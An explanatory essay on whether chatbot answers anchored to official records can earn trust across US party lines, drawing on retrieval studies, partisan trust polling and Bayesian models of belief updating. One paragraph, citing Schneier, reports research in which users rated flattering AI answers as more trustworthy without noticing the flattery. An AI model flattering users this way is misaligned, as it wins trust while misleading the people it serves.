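# Can AI answers based on official records earn trust across party lines?

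## What does it mean to anchor an AI answer to official records?

People now commonly use chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up, including facts about politics and government, such as who won a county, whether unemployment is rising, or which vaccines a baby should have. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking questions rather than producing writing or completing tasks. The facts in answers about public life often come, directly or indirectly, from a public body or a fact-checking organisation.

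Anchoring means making an AI system base a factual answer on named official sources and show them to the user. A reader who has no reason to trust a technology company can then check the answer by following the link to the vote count or the statute. But Americans of different parties do not trust official sources equally, and their trust also shifts when the presidency changes hands, so the same link may reassure one reader and put off another. Most of the research on this problem is American, though one of the closest looks at how these systems work comes from Iceland.

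### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. The model stores what it learns as billions of numerical settings, not as a collection of documents. If someone asks it for the US unemployment rate and it has no access to outside sources, it produces the words that its training made likely. The figure may well be right, but it cannot be newer than the training text, and the model has no document to consult. It generates references the same way, which is why early chatbots sometimes cited articles that did not exist.

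Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model documents to use in its answer. An institution first chooses a collection. Software converts each document into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and then does the same to the user's question. It picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's and pastes their text into the model's instructions, along with a request to answer from that text and cite it. Live web search also pastes in outside text, but the model writes the search queries and chooses among the pages that come back.

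The citation is added at this last stage. It identifies a text that the model had available when it wrote, but it does not guarantee that the sentence follows from the text or that the text is credible.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a real service. Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent site at the University of Iceland, answers questions about the European Union. It was preparing to reopen before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. The researchers put 287 questions to a Google Gemini model twice, once with about 670 expert-written articles from the site's archive and once with the open web. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs then judged a large share of the answers.

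Answers based on web search addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, against 48.5% for those based on the archive, whose articles dated from 2011 to 2013. When the archive lacked the material, the model usually reported this. But reviewers flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined. (The archive's rate was 6%, but reviewers could flag its articles only for being out of date, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.) Reviewers complained most about partisan outlets and opinion pieces, followed closely by answers that cited a secondary report when the primary source was available, a problem that anchoring should fix.

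The easiest fix was to give the model a list of trusted web domains and tell it to prefer them, but this raised the share of citations going to those domains only from 12% to 21%, compared with the same prompt without the list. Reliable anchoring therefore seems to require control over what the model can retrieve, and with the Icelandic archive, that control left a great many questions unanswered. Readers could not have spotted the weak sources from the prose, because web answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from the others in how well they read or whether they stayed on topic.

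### Four kinds of official-looking source

Controlling what an AI retrieves requires someone to choose the sources it can use. "Official sources" is a loose category, and the records in it differ in how much human judgment went into producing them.

An official record is a document or count that a public body makes in the course of its duties. Georgia's certified result for the 2020 presidential election, after a recount, gave Joe Biden 2,473,633 votes and Donald Trump 2,461,854. Officials use some judgement in such a count, mostly in borderline cases, when they decide whether a signature matches or what a stray mark on a ballot means, but they follow rules that existed before the votes came in. Records also sometimes establish less than people want. A court filing is good evidence that a plaintiff alleged fraud, but it isn't by itself evidence that fraud took place.

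The unemployment rate is an official statistic, a figure that a public agency estimates by a published method. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases it on monthly interviews with a sample of tens of thousands of households. It counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for a job and have recently looked for one, so the headline rate does not count someone who gave up looking a year ago as unemployed. This involves a good deal of judgement, but most of it goes into the definition and the method, which the agency applies the same way every month. A critic can therefore reject the definition without accusing anyone of falsifying the figures.

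An institutional judgement is the conclusion or recommendation of a public or expert body, which has to weigh the considerations afresh each time. A childhood vaccine schedule is one example. Trials can show how well a hepatitis B vaccine protects newborns, but whether to vaccinate all of them or only those whose mothers carry the virus also depends on how many infections the mothers' tests will miss and how much intervention seems reasonable to prevent one case. Two committees can therefore disagree after reading the same studies, and a new government can appoint a new committee.

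Fact-check verdicts come from organisations outside government, which rate claims as true, false or misleading. Suppose a politician says that unemployment is the lowest ever, when it is the lowest in fifty years. Even if nobody disputes the statistic, the fact-checker has to decide whether to check this claim rather than a rival's, whether to take "ever" literally, and whether to rate the claim "false" or "half true". The misinformation researcher Sacha Altay said in a January 2026 episode of the *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* that fact-checkers cannot check everything, so any measure of falsehood built on their output reflects their choices about what to check.

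Fact-checkers' verdicts are nonetheless a tempting anchor, because they already address the claims people argue about. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that standard models did poorly as fact-checkers but improved significantly when given a curated database of fact-checks. A chatbot asked about election fraud in Georgia could accurately cite the certified count, a court's ruling or a fact-checker's rating, but a sceptic would have to dispute something different in each case.

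### Trust, belief and use

Researchers who ask whether an anchored answer "works" may be measuring stated trust, belief updating or uptake. Stated trust is how far people say in a survey that they trust a source. Belief updating is the change in what a person thinks is true after seeing new information. Experimenters usually measure it by asking for an estimate before and after, or by comparing people who saw the information with people who did not. Uptake is whether people choose a chatbot, return to it and recommend it.

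People's trust in a statistical agency, their beliefs about what it measures and their use of a chatbot can change independently. For example, a woman might tell a pollster that she has no confidence in the Bureau of Labor Statistics and guess that unemployment is 10%. After a chatbot shows her the Bureau's figure of 4%, she changes her guess to 7%. Her belief has moved halfway to the official figure, but her opinion of the Bureau hasn't changed. She uses the chatbot again the next morning because it writes good cover letters, a reason unrelated to unemployment or the Bureau. Her brother trusts the Bureau completely and already knew the figure, so he learns nothing from seeing it again, and he never uses chatbots.

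Real data show similar gaps. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, describes research in which participants rated flattering AI answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and said they were likelier to come back for advice, yet could not tell which answers were flattering. Flattery raised trust and intended use without giving people better information. People can also use chatbots heavily despite doubts about them. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them at least weekly. F-Secure sells security software and has an interest in finding worried customers, and a concern is milder than distrust. Still, a chatbot's popularity doesn't show that people trust its answers, let alone the agencies it cites.

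The outcome that matters depends on who is asking. A company will watch uptake, but anyone who hopes AI might give Republicans and Democrats a common set of facts needs people in both parties to update their beliefs.

### The case for optimism

The British philosopher Dan Williams set out the best-known version of that hope in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on his site Conspicuous Cognition on 3 March 2026. The essay spread quickly, and by the end of March the Financial Times was using the word "technocratising", which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits to Williams.

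Williams argues that social media helped populism by showing voters views that elites had kept to the margins and by making it easier to organise around them. He thinks brainwashing with fake news had little to do with it. Chatbots, by contrast, "shift influence back towards expert opinion", a line that Roper (2026) quotes with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* This is partly for commercial reasons, since companies that hope to make fortunes by selling expert-level intelligence gain little from a product that produces partisan nonsense, and they face legal and reputational trouble if it does. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) similarly argues that a law firm will not pay for summaries of case law that are entertaining and wrong.

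The second half of Williams's argument is that chatbots are more persuasive than the experts whose views they carry. According to the news site Hvylya's account of his reasoning, a chatbot can apply encyclopaedic knowledge to one person's particular doubt and answer any number of follow-up questions without getting tired or cross. Experts often come across as condescending, sometimes deliberately, while a chatbot offers the same content "without such status threats". Vox adds that the conversation is generally private, so people can concede a point without losing face.

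If Williams is right, much of an answer's persuasive power comes from its explanation, and an answer that only said "according to the CDC" would lose most of the advantage. His essay supports patient argument more than appeals to official sources.

Some evidence supports him. Vox describes a 2024 study in which believers in conspiracy theories, including people who denied the 2020 election result, made lasting changes to their beliefs after long debates with a chatbot. It also cites an analysis of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, on the platform X. The two agreed in a majority of cases and strongly diverged in only a small fraction. When researchers ran Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, though this will persuade only readers who accept fact-checkers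 as the standard.

Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and, Hvylya reports, says his own heavy use of chatbots influenced his view most. He expects an effect "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism. He also grants that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and that machines pulling everyone towards it "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society", meaning the range of views and ways of knowing. Like Williams, Hvylya traces the difficulty to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who proposed a century ago that "intelligence bureaus" should assemble the facts and explain them to the public. Lippmann more or less assumed that the bureaus would serve the public well.

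American television offers a precedent for what Williams describes. Matthews, who thinks chatbots will bring people's pictures of reality closer together, notes that in the mid-1960s 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts, all of which relied overwhelmingly on official sources. The newscasts gave viewers a shared but slanted picture of reality. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging segregation on buses in the South.

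Others doubt the forecast itself. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, predicts that AI will weaken the authority of experts. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep consuming little political news whatever the technology, so lasting, large-scale shifts in opinion will be rare.

The opposing worry is that people who think the other side has captured public agencies, universities and newspapers will also distrust an AI that defers to them. Many Americans already see chatbots as partisan. In January 2026 Grok contradicted its owner, Elon Musk, about whether Renee Good had tried to run people over before an immigration agent shot her in Minneapolis. Its answer agreed with the mainstream press and other chatbots, and by Matthews's account it displeased many of the conservatives who read it. Some on the left are suspicious too. The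 British blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) argues that AI attracts centrists because it offers control, and that talk of expert consensus disguises this. Roper, who likes Williams's essay, still asks what happens to the evidence when a few companies own the models that select and summarise it. A link to a certified vote count partly addresses Roper's concern, since anyone can open it, but it does much less to persuade a reader who thinks the people who certified the count were lying.

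## How far does trust in fact-checkers and official figures split by party?

Polls show that the party gap in Americans' trust varies widely between fact-checkers, federal agencies, government statistics and certified election results. A small gap may mean that both parties distrust a source about equally. For some sources, the same party has been more trusting under every recent president, while for others the gap has closed or reversed when the other party won the White House.

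### Fact-checkers

The best-known survey result on fact-checkers dates from early 2019, when 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that fact-checkers tend to favour one side (Walker and Gottfried, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*, 2019). Independents divided almost evenly, though those who leaned towards a party answered more like its members.

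When Pew asked the same question about news organisations, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said they favour one side. Republicans were therefore less likely to see bias in fact-checkers than in the press. The party gap was still wider for fact-checkers (41 points, against 32 for news organisations), because many Democrats who thought the press was one-sided did not think the same of fact-checkers.

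That survey came before the pandemic, the 2020 election and Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. More recent polls have tended to ask whether social media companies should use fact-checkers, which is a different question. In Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025), 73% of Democrats, 62% of independents and 55% of Republicans found it acceptable for platforms to have independent fact-checkers verify doubtful health posts. David Rand and Cameron Martel of MIT polled nearly 1,000 people in the same month and report in The Hill's *We need content moderation* that 63% of Republicans supported putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false. Only 11% of Republicans wanted platforms to leave the job entirely to users.

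These results are compatible with Pew's, because a person may believe that fact-checkers favour one side and still not want the people being checked to judge their own claims.

*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring trust. In the summer of 2023, 3,000 Americans rated the legitimacy of imaginary panels that would decide whether online posts were harmfully misleading. Participants had to assume they disagreed with the panel's decision, since almost anyone will accept a decision they agree with. Panels of professional fact-checkers scored about 4.1 on a seven-point scale, almost level with specialists in the relevant field and nearly half a point above journalists. Republicans rated the expert panels lower than Democrats did, but still rated them above a panel of three ordinary people with no qualifications.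 Lay panels could match the experts if they were large, had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the posts.

The gap looks smaller again when people judge a particular fact-check. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed a politically balanced group of Americans misleading posts with either a short warning flag or a written note explaining the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, Trump supporters gave the fact-checks an average trust rating of 0.56 and Biden supporters 0.64. Both averages were above the midpoint, and the difference equals about half a point on the seven-point scale participants used. Trust averaged 0.58 when the misleading post suited the reader's politics and 0.62 when it suited the other side's. Some of the ratings were for notes by ordinary users, not professional fact-checkers. Still, the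 result suggests that people who call fact-checkers biased in general will often accept a fact-check when they can see the misleading post.

The split in trust can also depend on which organisation is named on the fact-check. In August 2023, Habib, Elsharawy and Rahman (2024), in *I don't trust them*, showed 654 people headlines about Covid vaccines and about Muslims, each with a label saying that a named organisation had found inaccuracies. Conservatives trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Health and Human Services, the World Health Organization and CNN less than liberals did. The researchers found no significant difference for Poynter.org, the site of a journalism non-profit that runs an international network of fact-checkers, and they suggest that dedicated fact-checkers may come across as neutral. This evidence is weak because only about 80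 people rated each organisation on each topic, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. Poynter may also be too obscure to have a partisan reputation.

A common complaint about fact-checkers is that they check Republicans more often than Democrats. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted how often each member of Congress was fact-checked from 2018 to 2021 and found that Republicans were not checked more often. This doesn't settle whether fact-checkers are fair, since a critic could still object to the statements chosen or to the verdicts.

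People on the right are more sceptical in each of these comparisons except the one for Poynter, so Pew's gap probably still exists, but later polls don't show whether it is still 41 points. Trust in the national press, which Pew has measured many times, has split by party in a similar way. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), Democrats have been more trusting than Republicans in every survey since 2016, under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again. The gap was 13 points in early 2016, 43 in June 2021 and 23 in September 2026, when 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans had at least some trust in national news.

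### Federal agencies

Trust in federal agencies has moved much more with the presidency. The longest useful series comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, working with USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data. The pollsters ask people how much they trust federal agencies for information about the government. The percentages below, from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), show the share of people who said at least "a moderate amount".

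| | September 2020 (Trump) | July–August 2024 (Biden) | July–August 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

(The summary at the front of the slides describes the 2024 and 2026 figures as "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust. That is a mistake: the chart itself and the press release from AP-NORC (2026) both give the lower threshold.)

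Republican trust was practically the same in the two Trump years and much lower under Biden, as one would expect if Republicans were mainly judging the president. The Democratic figures are harder to explain that way, because Trump was president in both 2020 and 2026, yet Democratic trust was 15 points lower in 2026. In the AP's report on the poll, *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them*, Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026) connect the fall to Trump's attempts to dismantle parts of the bureaucracy. Thousands of federal employees, including statisticians, have left or lost their jobs. A Maryland Democrat they interviewed pointed to the government's shifting health recommendations. Part of the Democratic decline is therefore probably a reaction to what the government has done, as well as the usual dislike of the other party's president.

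Trust in the agencies now appears similarly low in both parties. Democrats led by 46 points in 2024 and Republicans led by eight in 2026, but the samples are small and the margin of error on the 2026 difference is nearly nine points. AP-NORC's statement that trust has "flipped along party lines" therefore overstates the present gap. Little of the remaining trust is strong. In 2026 only 9% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats trusted the agencies "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and almost all of the Republican recovery was in the "moderate amount" category.

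Republicans' trust nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026, but this doesn't seem to be because they now think the agencies are independent. Over the same period, the share of Republicans who say the president's political beliefs have a lot of influence over federal information rose from 45% to 55%. Among Democrats it was 63%. Americans are less likely to suspect agency employees, whose beliefs 26% of adults say have that much influence.

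People may also answer differently about officials and about the agencies they work for. Ipsos' *The shifting political landscape of what we trust* reports that in August 2020 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe statements from government officials, by 45% to 33%. During the 2024 election season, Democrats were more likely to believe them, by 59% to 35%. But a month after the 2020 Ipsos survey, AP-NORC found that Democrats trusted federal agencies slightly more than Republicans did. Many Democrats at that time seem to have distrusted Trump's officials but still had some trust in the agencies. Ipsos also found high confidence in government records, although a party split was starting to appear there too.

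"Federal agencies" is a very broad label, and people who tell AP-NORC that they distrust them might have different agencies in mind. YouGov asked about agencies by name in a February 2026 poll. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was called untrustworthy by 82% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans, and the Department of Justice by 53% and 15%. But Republicans were warier than Democrats of the CDC (36% to 26%) and the Environmental Protection Agency (30% to 20%), even though a Republican administration was running both. Those two agencies' reputations evidently outlast a change of president. Most Americans trusted the National Park Service and NASA.

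### Official statistics

Trust in statistics should split less by party, since an agency computes the unemployment rate the same way whoever is president. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found some support for this in March 2026, when 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they tend to trust federal statistics, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the same poll, 69% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the federal government, compared with 32% of Republicans. Many Democrats therefore seem to distrust the government but not its statistics. Among all adults, 72% thought the government should keep collecting statistics regardless of politics.

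Independents were the most doubtful group, with 39% tending to trust the figures. An AI company that chose sources solely to narrow the gap between the two parties could still fail to earn independents' trust.

The party gap is small, but trust is also fairly weak. Only 20% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in federal statistics, down from 27% in June 2025, and among Democrats the figure fell from 33% to 21%. A monthly series in the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* gives higher estimates. It estimates that 55% of adults tended to trust federal statistics in June 2025, between 48% and 51% from December to the following April, and 51% in September 2026. Roughly half of adults trust the figures by this measure, and trust may have slipped a little, though the difference between the first and last estimates is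 within sampling error.

YouGov's results appear to contradict those from SSRS. In a second poll, which ended on 1 March 2026, 67% of Republicans and only 22% of Democrats trusted "the data reported about the economy by the federal government", a gap of 45 points. SSRS began its interviews less than three weeks later, so changes in opinion over time can't explain much of the discrepancy. YouGov samples people who signed up for its panel, while SSRS recruits at random by post, but this seems unlikely to account for a 28-point difference between the polls among Democrats.

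Question wording probably accounts for most of the difference between the two polls. SSRS asked about federal statistics such as the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity figures, which mostly sound like the work of technicians. YouGov asked about the economy, for which voters blame or credit the president, and about what the government "reported", which may bring to mind a president boasting about jobs. YouGov's own data support this explanation, because the party gaps were much smaller when it asked about individual figures. On inflation, 40% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans called the reported rate untrustworthy, and on the number of sexual assaults, 42% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the same.

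The share of Democrats who trusted federal economic data fell from 54% in March 2025 to 22% in early 2026. An earlier YouGov headline, "Democrats are more likely than Republicans to trust government statistics", was out of date by then. Trump had already been in office for about two months at the time of the March 2025 poll, so his inauguration alone doesn't explain the drop. Between the two polls he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, among other things. Republicans, meanwhile, became less distrustful of some figures. The share who thought the count of violent crimes untrustworthy fell from 48% in March 2025 to 27% a year later.

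People who distrust a statistic often believe it is wrong in a particular direction. Among Democrats, 62% believe the government underestimates unemployment and 59% believe it underestimates inflation, compared with 26% and 28% of Republicans. Either error would make the administration look better. Some of these respondents may only mean that the official definition of unemployment is too narrow. Still, a Democrat who thinks the government underestimates unemployment may well take a reported rate of 4% as a minimum.

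All of these polls are American, and the swings may occur partly because a new president can replace the people in charge of the agencies. In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, reports to Parliament rather than to a government minister. That should give supporters of a defeated party less reason to change their minds about the unemployment rate after an election, though they could still suspect interference.

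### Crime, the budget and vaccines

AP-NORC also asked how much people trust federal information on twelve topics, and the party gap varies considerably by topic. According to Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans trust the government's information about crime only a little or not at all. For the federal budget, the figures are 61% and 42%. Such gaps are much wider than in Trump's first term, when Democrats were only somewhat more doubtful than Republicans. The gaps also widened under Biden, but then Republicans were more mistrustful.

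Vaccination is the exception, with almost no party gap. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about vaccine recommendations and safety. Of the twelve topics, only abortion draws as much distrust. Federal vaccine advice would therefore rank near the top of a list of sources that the two parties view alike, but it would persuade very few people.

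Democrats and Republicans may have given the same answer for opposite reasons. A Democrat may distrust the current advice because the Trump administration changed it, while a Republican may still be angry about what the CDC said during the pandemic. AP-NORC didn't ask people for their reasons. An individual's trust also doesn't always follow party. Jeremy Cove, a Trump voter from Missouri, told the AP that he trusts the administration on vaccines but disagrees with it about climate change.

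AP-NORC found that only 14% of adults have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about the budget, and 17% have as much trust in federal vaccine recommendations. Much of the budget information consists of records of spending, so these results don't show trust falling steadily as sources involve more judgement. One reason may be that the question was about "information from the federal government", which covers a press secretary's claims about the deficit as well as the Treasury's accounts. The results are better evidence of how people see the government as a source on each subject than of how they would react to a particular document.

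Strong trust in the government doesn't exceed 19% on any of the twelve topics. Since 2024 it has fallen from 25% to 15% for jobs and unemployment and from 26% to 18% for inflation. Still, 62% of adults say they have looked something up on a federal website, about the same share as in 2024.

### Certified election results

When AP-NORC asked in the summer of 2026 how much people trusted government certifications to give accurate information about the outcome of the November midterms, 34% said a great deal or quite a bit, 33% a moderate amount, and 32% little or not at all. Opinion was this divided even though the certified vote total ought to be the easiest official record to trust, because officials of both parties help to produce it.

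Among Democrats, 44% expressed strong trust, down from 65% in 2024. The Republican figure was lower, at 29%, and had barely risen. Republican trust in federal agencies, by contrast, recovered once Trump was back in office. State and local officials certify elections, so a new president doesn't put new people in charge of the count. Trump has also kept repeating debunked claims of mass fraud in 2020, which is unlikely to encourage his supporters to trust the process.

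The Democratic decline is more surprising because the federal government doesn't certify the results. A likely explanation is fear of federal interference. Among all adults, 46% were extremely or very concerned that the federal government would tamper with the results, and 45% that it would press state officials to change how they certify or report them. Kim Murza, a Democrat in Colorado, told the AP that she has faith in the country's ability to run fair elections but worries about the administration. A voter like her might distrust the certified results in 2026 for almost the opposite reason to a Republican who thinks local officials stole the 2020 election.

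The poll was also about an election that hadn't yet taken place, so it doesn't show how many people would reject the certified count for a particular county in 2020 if they saw it. YouGov's closest question, on official figures for how many people vote in national elections, doesn't show this either, but trust in those figures fell from 43% in March 2025 to 30% a year later.

Trust in certification was weak, but it was still higher than trust in any of the other seven sources on AP-NORC's list. National news organisations came next, strongly trusted by 30% of adults, compared with 17% for Trump and 15% for AI-powered search results. An AI search engine that quotes a certified count is therefore relying on a source that more Americans strongly trust.

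## What should we expect when a distrusted source speaks through an AI?

Opinion polls measure how much people say they trust a source, but not how much they would learn from it. Probability theory suggests that someone who distrusts an official count should usually still shift their own estimate towards it, though not as far as someone who trusts it. When a chatbot quotes the count, the reader has to judge the chatbot as well, and a citation can settle only the doubt about the chatbot. This reasoning assumes that people are trying to get the facts right. According to a rival theory, motivated reasoning, they often believe whatever suits their political side.

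### How far a report should move someone

Suppose Maria and Tom both read that, according to the official count, violent crime fell last year. How much weight each of them should give this depends on two guesses: how probable it was that the count would show a fall if crime really fell, and how probable it was if crime didn't fall. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

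posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before seeing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Even odds are a probability of 0.50, and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 0.90.

Maria trusts the count. She thinks it would show a fall with probability 0.9 if crime fell and 0.1 if it didn't, a ratio of 9. If she was undecided beforehand, a reported fall raises her probability that crime fell from 0.50 to 0.90. Tom suspects that officials like to announce falling crime, so he puts the same two probabilities at 0.7 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.4. If he was also undecided, his probability that crime fell rises from 0.50 to only 0.58.

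Tom still learns something, because even a count he considers unreliable is a little more likely to show a fall if there was one. He would learn nothing only if he thought the count equally likely to show a fall whether or not there was one. In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines climate sceptics who come close to this. They think scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it weren't, so a new report raises their belief in climate change from 1% to 1.01%.

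Now suppose that before reading the count, Maria puts the chance that crime fell at 0.70 and Tom puts it at 0.30. The count raises Maria's estimate to 0.95 and Tom's to 0.38. The gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.58, even though both moved towards the official figure. If Tom had trusted the count as much as Maria does, he would have reached 0.79 and the gap would have shrunk to 0.16.

The gap between the parties' beliefs can widen even when everyone gives the evidence the same weight. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study on climate change. All six assign it a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning they judge its findings three times as likely if humans are the main cause of warming as if they aren't. Two of the Republicans had already taken the study into account, so their beliefs don't change.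 The Democrats' average belief that humans are the main cause rises from about 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%. An experimenter therefore can't conclude from the wider gap alone that either side reasoned badly.

### The chatbot as a relay

Suppose Maria and Tom get the crime figure from a chatbot instead. Each thinks the chatbot reports the count faithfully with probability *f* and otherwise answers at random, with an even chance of saying that crime fell. If crime fell, Maria expects the chatbot to say so with probability *f* × 0.9 + (1 − *f*) × 0.5. When *f* is 0.6, this is 0.74, and the probability of the same answer if crime didn't fall is 0.26. For Tom, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.50. The table shows each person's updated belief, starting from 0.50.

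| Chance that the chatbot is faithful (*f*) | Maria, who trusts the count | Tom, who distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

A link to the count lets readers check what the chatbot told them, so it raises *f* towards 1. Maria gains 16 points from this, and Tom only three. A citation reduces doubt about the AI but not about the record, so the people who already trusted the record benefit most.

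Better sourcing alone can't raise Tom's confidence above 0.58. For that he would need other evidence, such as hospital admissions for assault. If he gave those figures a likelihood ratio of 3 and believed they were independent of the police, he would reach 0.81. Three newspapers repeating the official count would add nothing. The chatbot could also try to change Tom's opinion of the count by explaining how the police compile it and answering his objections. This is closer to what Dan Williams means when he says chatbots can make expert opinion more persuasive.

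Citations should matter most when an answer surprises someone who trusts the record. Suppose Maria had put the chance that crime fell at only 0.10. She would then expect the count to show a fall just 18% of the time, while a chatbot answering at random would report a fall 50% of the time. When the chatbot reports a fall, she therefore trusts it less. Her estimate of *f* drops from 0.6 to 0.35, and her belief that crime fell rises only to 0.24. If she opens a link and sees the count, that belief rises to 0.50. Tom, starting from the same belief, would hardly change his opinion of the chatbot, because he expects officials to announce a fall whether or not crime fell.

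Philosophers have built several models of partly reliable sources, which differ in their details. *Formal models of source reliability* compares two of the best known, by Bovens and Hartmann and by Olsson, and concludes that important questions about how people ought to reason remain unresolved. The assumption that errors are random is especially doubtful here, because many people who distrust a chatbot think it leans a particular way.

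### Why unflattering news is persuasive

People who suspect a source of leaning one way should treat its good and bad news very differently. Suppose a voter thinks the government's economic reports flatter the president. She believes the government would publish a good report with probability 0.95 in good times and 0.7 in bad times. A good report is then only about 1.4 times as likely in good times as in bad, so if she was undecided, it raises her probability that times are good from 0.5 to 0.58.

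By her estimate, a bad report has probability 0.05 in good times and 0.30 in bad times. Since a bad report is six times as likely in bad times, seeing one raises her probability that times are bad from 0.50 to 0.86. She finds it convincing because she thinks the government would seldom publish one without good reason. But she won't see many, since she expects most reports to be good even in bad times. The argument works only if she suspects the statisticians of making conditions look better than they are. If she thought they were merely careless, she would discount good and bad news alike.

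The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with a perceived slant. Suppose Tom thinks his chatbot claims that crime fell whenever it isn't faithfully reporting the count. With *f* at 0.6, its report of a fall raises his probability that crime fell from 0.50 to only 0.54. He would give a report that crime had not fallen as much weight as the count itself, because he thinks the chatbot would never make that up.

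People can also correct a figure for the bias they suspect. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) models this correction. In the model, a person who thinks the government understates inflation by ten points treats an official 10% roughly as she would an unofficial 20%. If the official figure is still lower than she expected, she partly lowers her estimate of inflation and partly concludes that the government is lying by more than she had thought. An experiment in Argentina, where the government was manipulating its inflation figures, fits the model well. Argentines also reacted more strongly to news of higher inflation than to news of lower inflation. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people did not suspect the bad news because the government had no motive to invent it, but they have no similar experiment from before the manipulation for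 comparison.

### Where unequal trust comes from

Bayes' rule shows what to do with a likelihood ratio but not how to choose one. In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (2024), people learn how accurate a source is by comparing its reports with their own reasoning and experience, which they wrongly take to be unbiased. In the simplest version of the model, a person's trust in a source settles at:

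source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) ÷ accuracy of the person's own reasoning

Accuracy here means how strongly a source or a person's reasoning correlates with the truth, and bias means how closely its errors track a conservative or liberal position. Suppose a conservative's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a slight conservative bias of 0.1, and a conservative outlet has an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.6. The conservative's trust in the outlet settles at 0.6, twice what its accuracy warrants, while a liberal with an equally slight liberal bias ends up with no trust in it. Both come to trust an unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.5 at the warranted level of 0.5, so the conservative trusts the less accurate outlet more.

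Small biases have such large effects because the formula divides by the accuracy of a person's own reasoning. Someone can check a claim about potholes by driving to work, but she can learn very little from her own street about national crime or unemployment, the subjects on which people most need official figures. Reading a wider range of outlets doesn't necessarily help, since she judges each by the same faulty standard.

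In the model, conservatives and liberals who know which answer each party prefers both see an unbiased source as leaning towards the other side, because each group has come to believe that its own party is usually closer to the truth. If people judge chatbots the same way, both groups would see even a chatbot that quoted every official record faithfully as slanted against them.

### The rival account: motivated reasoning

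Everyone described so far wants to know the truth, even if they judge sources badly. Kahan argues that on politically charged questions people often choose the likelihood ratio to suit their group. Someone whose friends all think crime is soaring gives little weight to a count that shows a fall, because believing it would put her at odds with them. He points out that this can be sensible for an individual, because her opinion about crime has almost no effect on policy but may well affect her friendships.

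Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes the idea as an extra term in Bayes' rule. Put in terms of odds, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive

The motive term is above 1 for welcome conclusions and below 1 for unwelcome ones. It equals 1 for someone with no political motive, so the ordinary rule applies unchanged.

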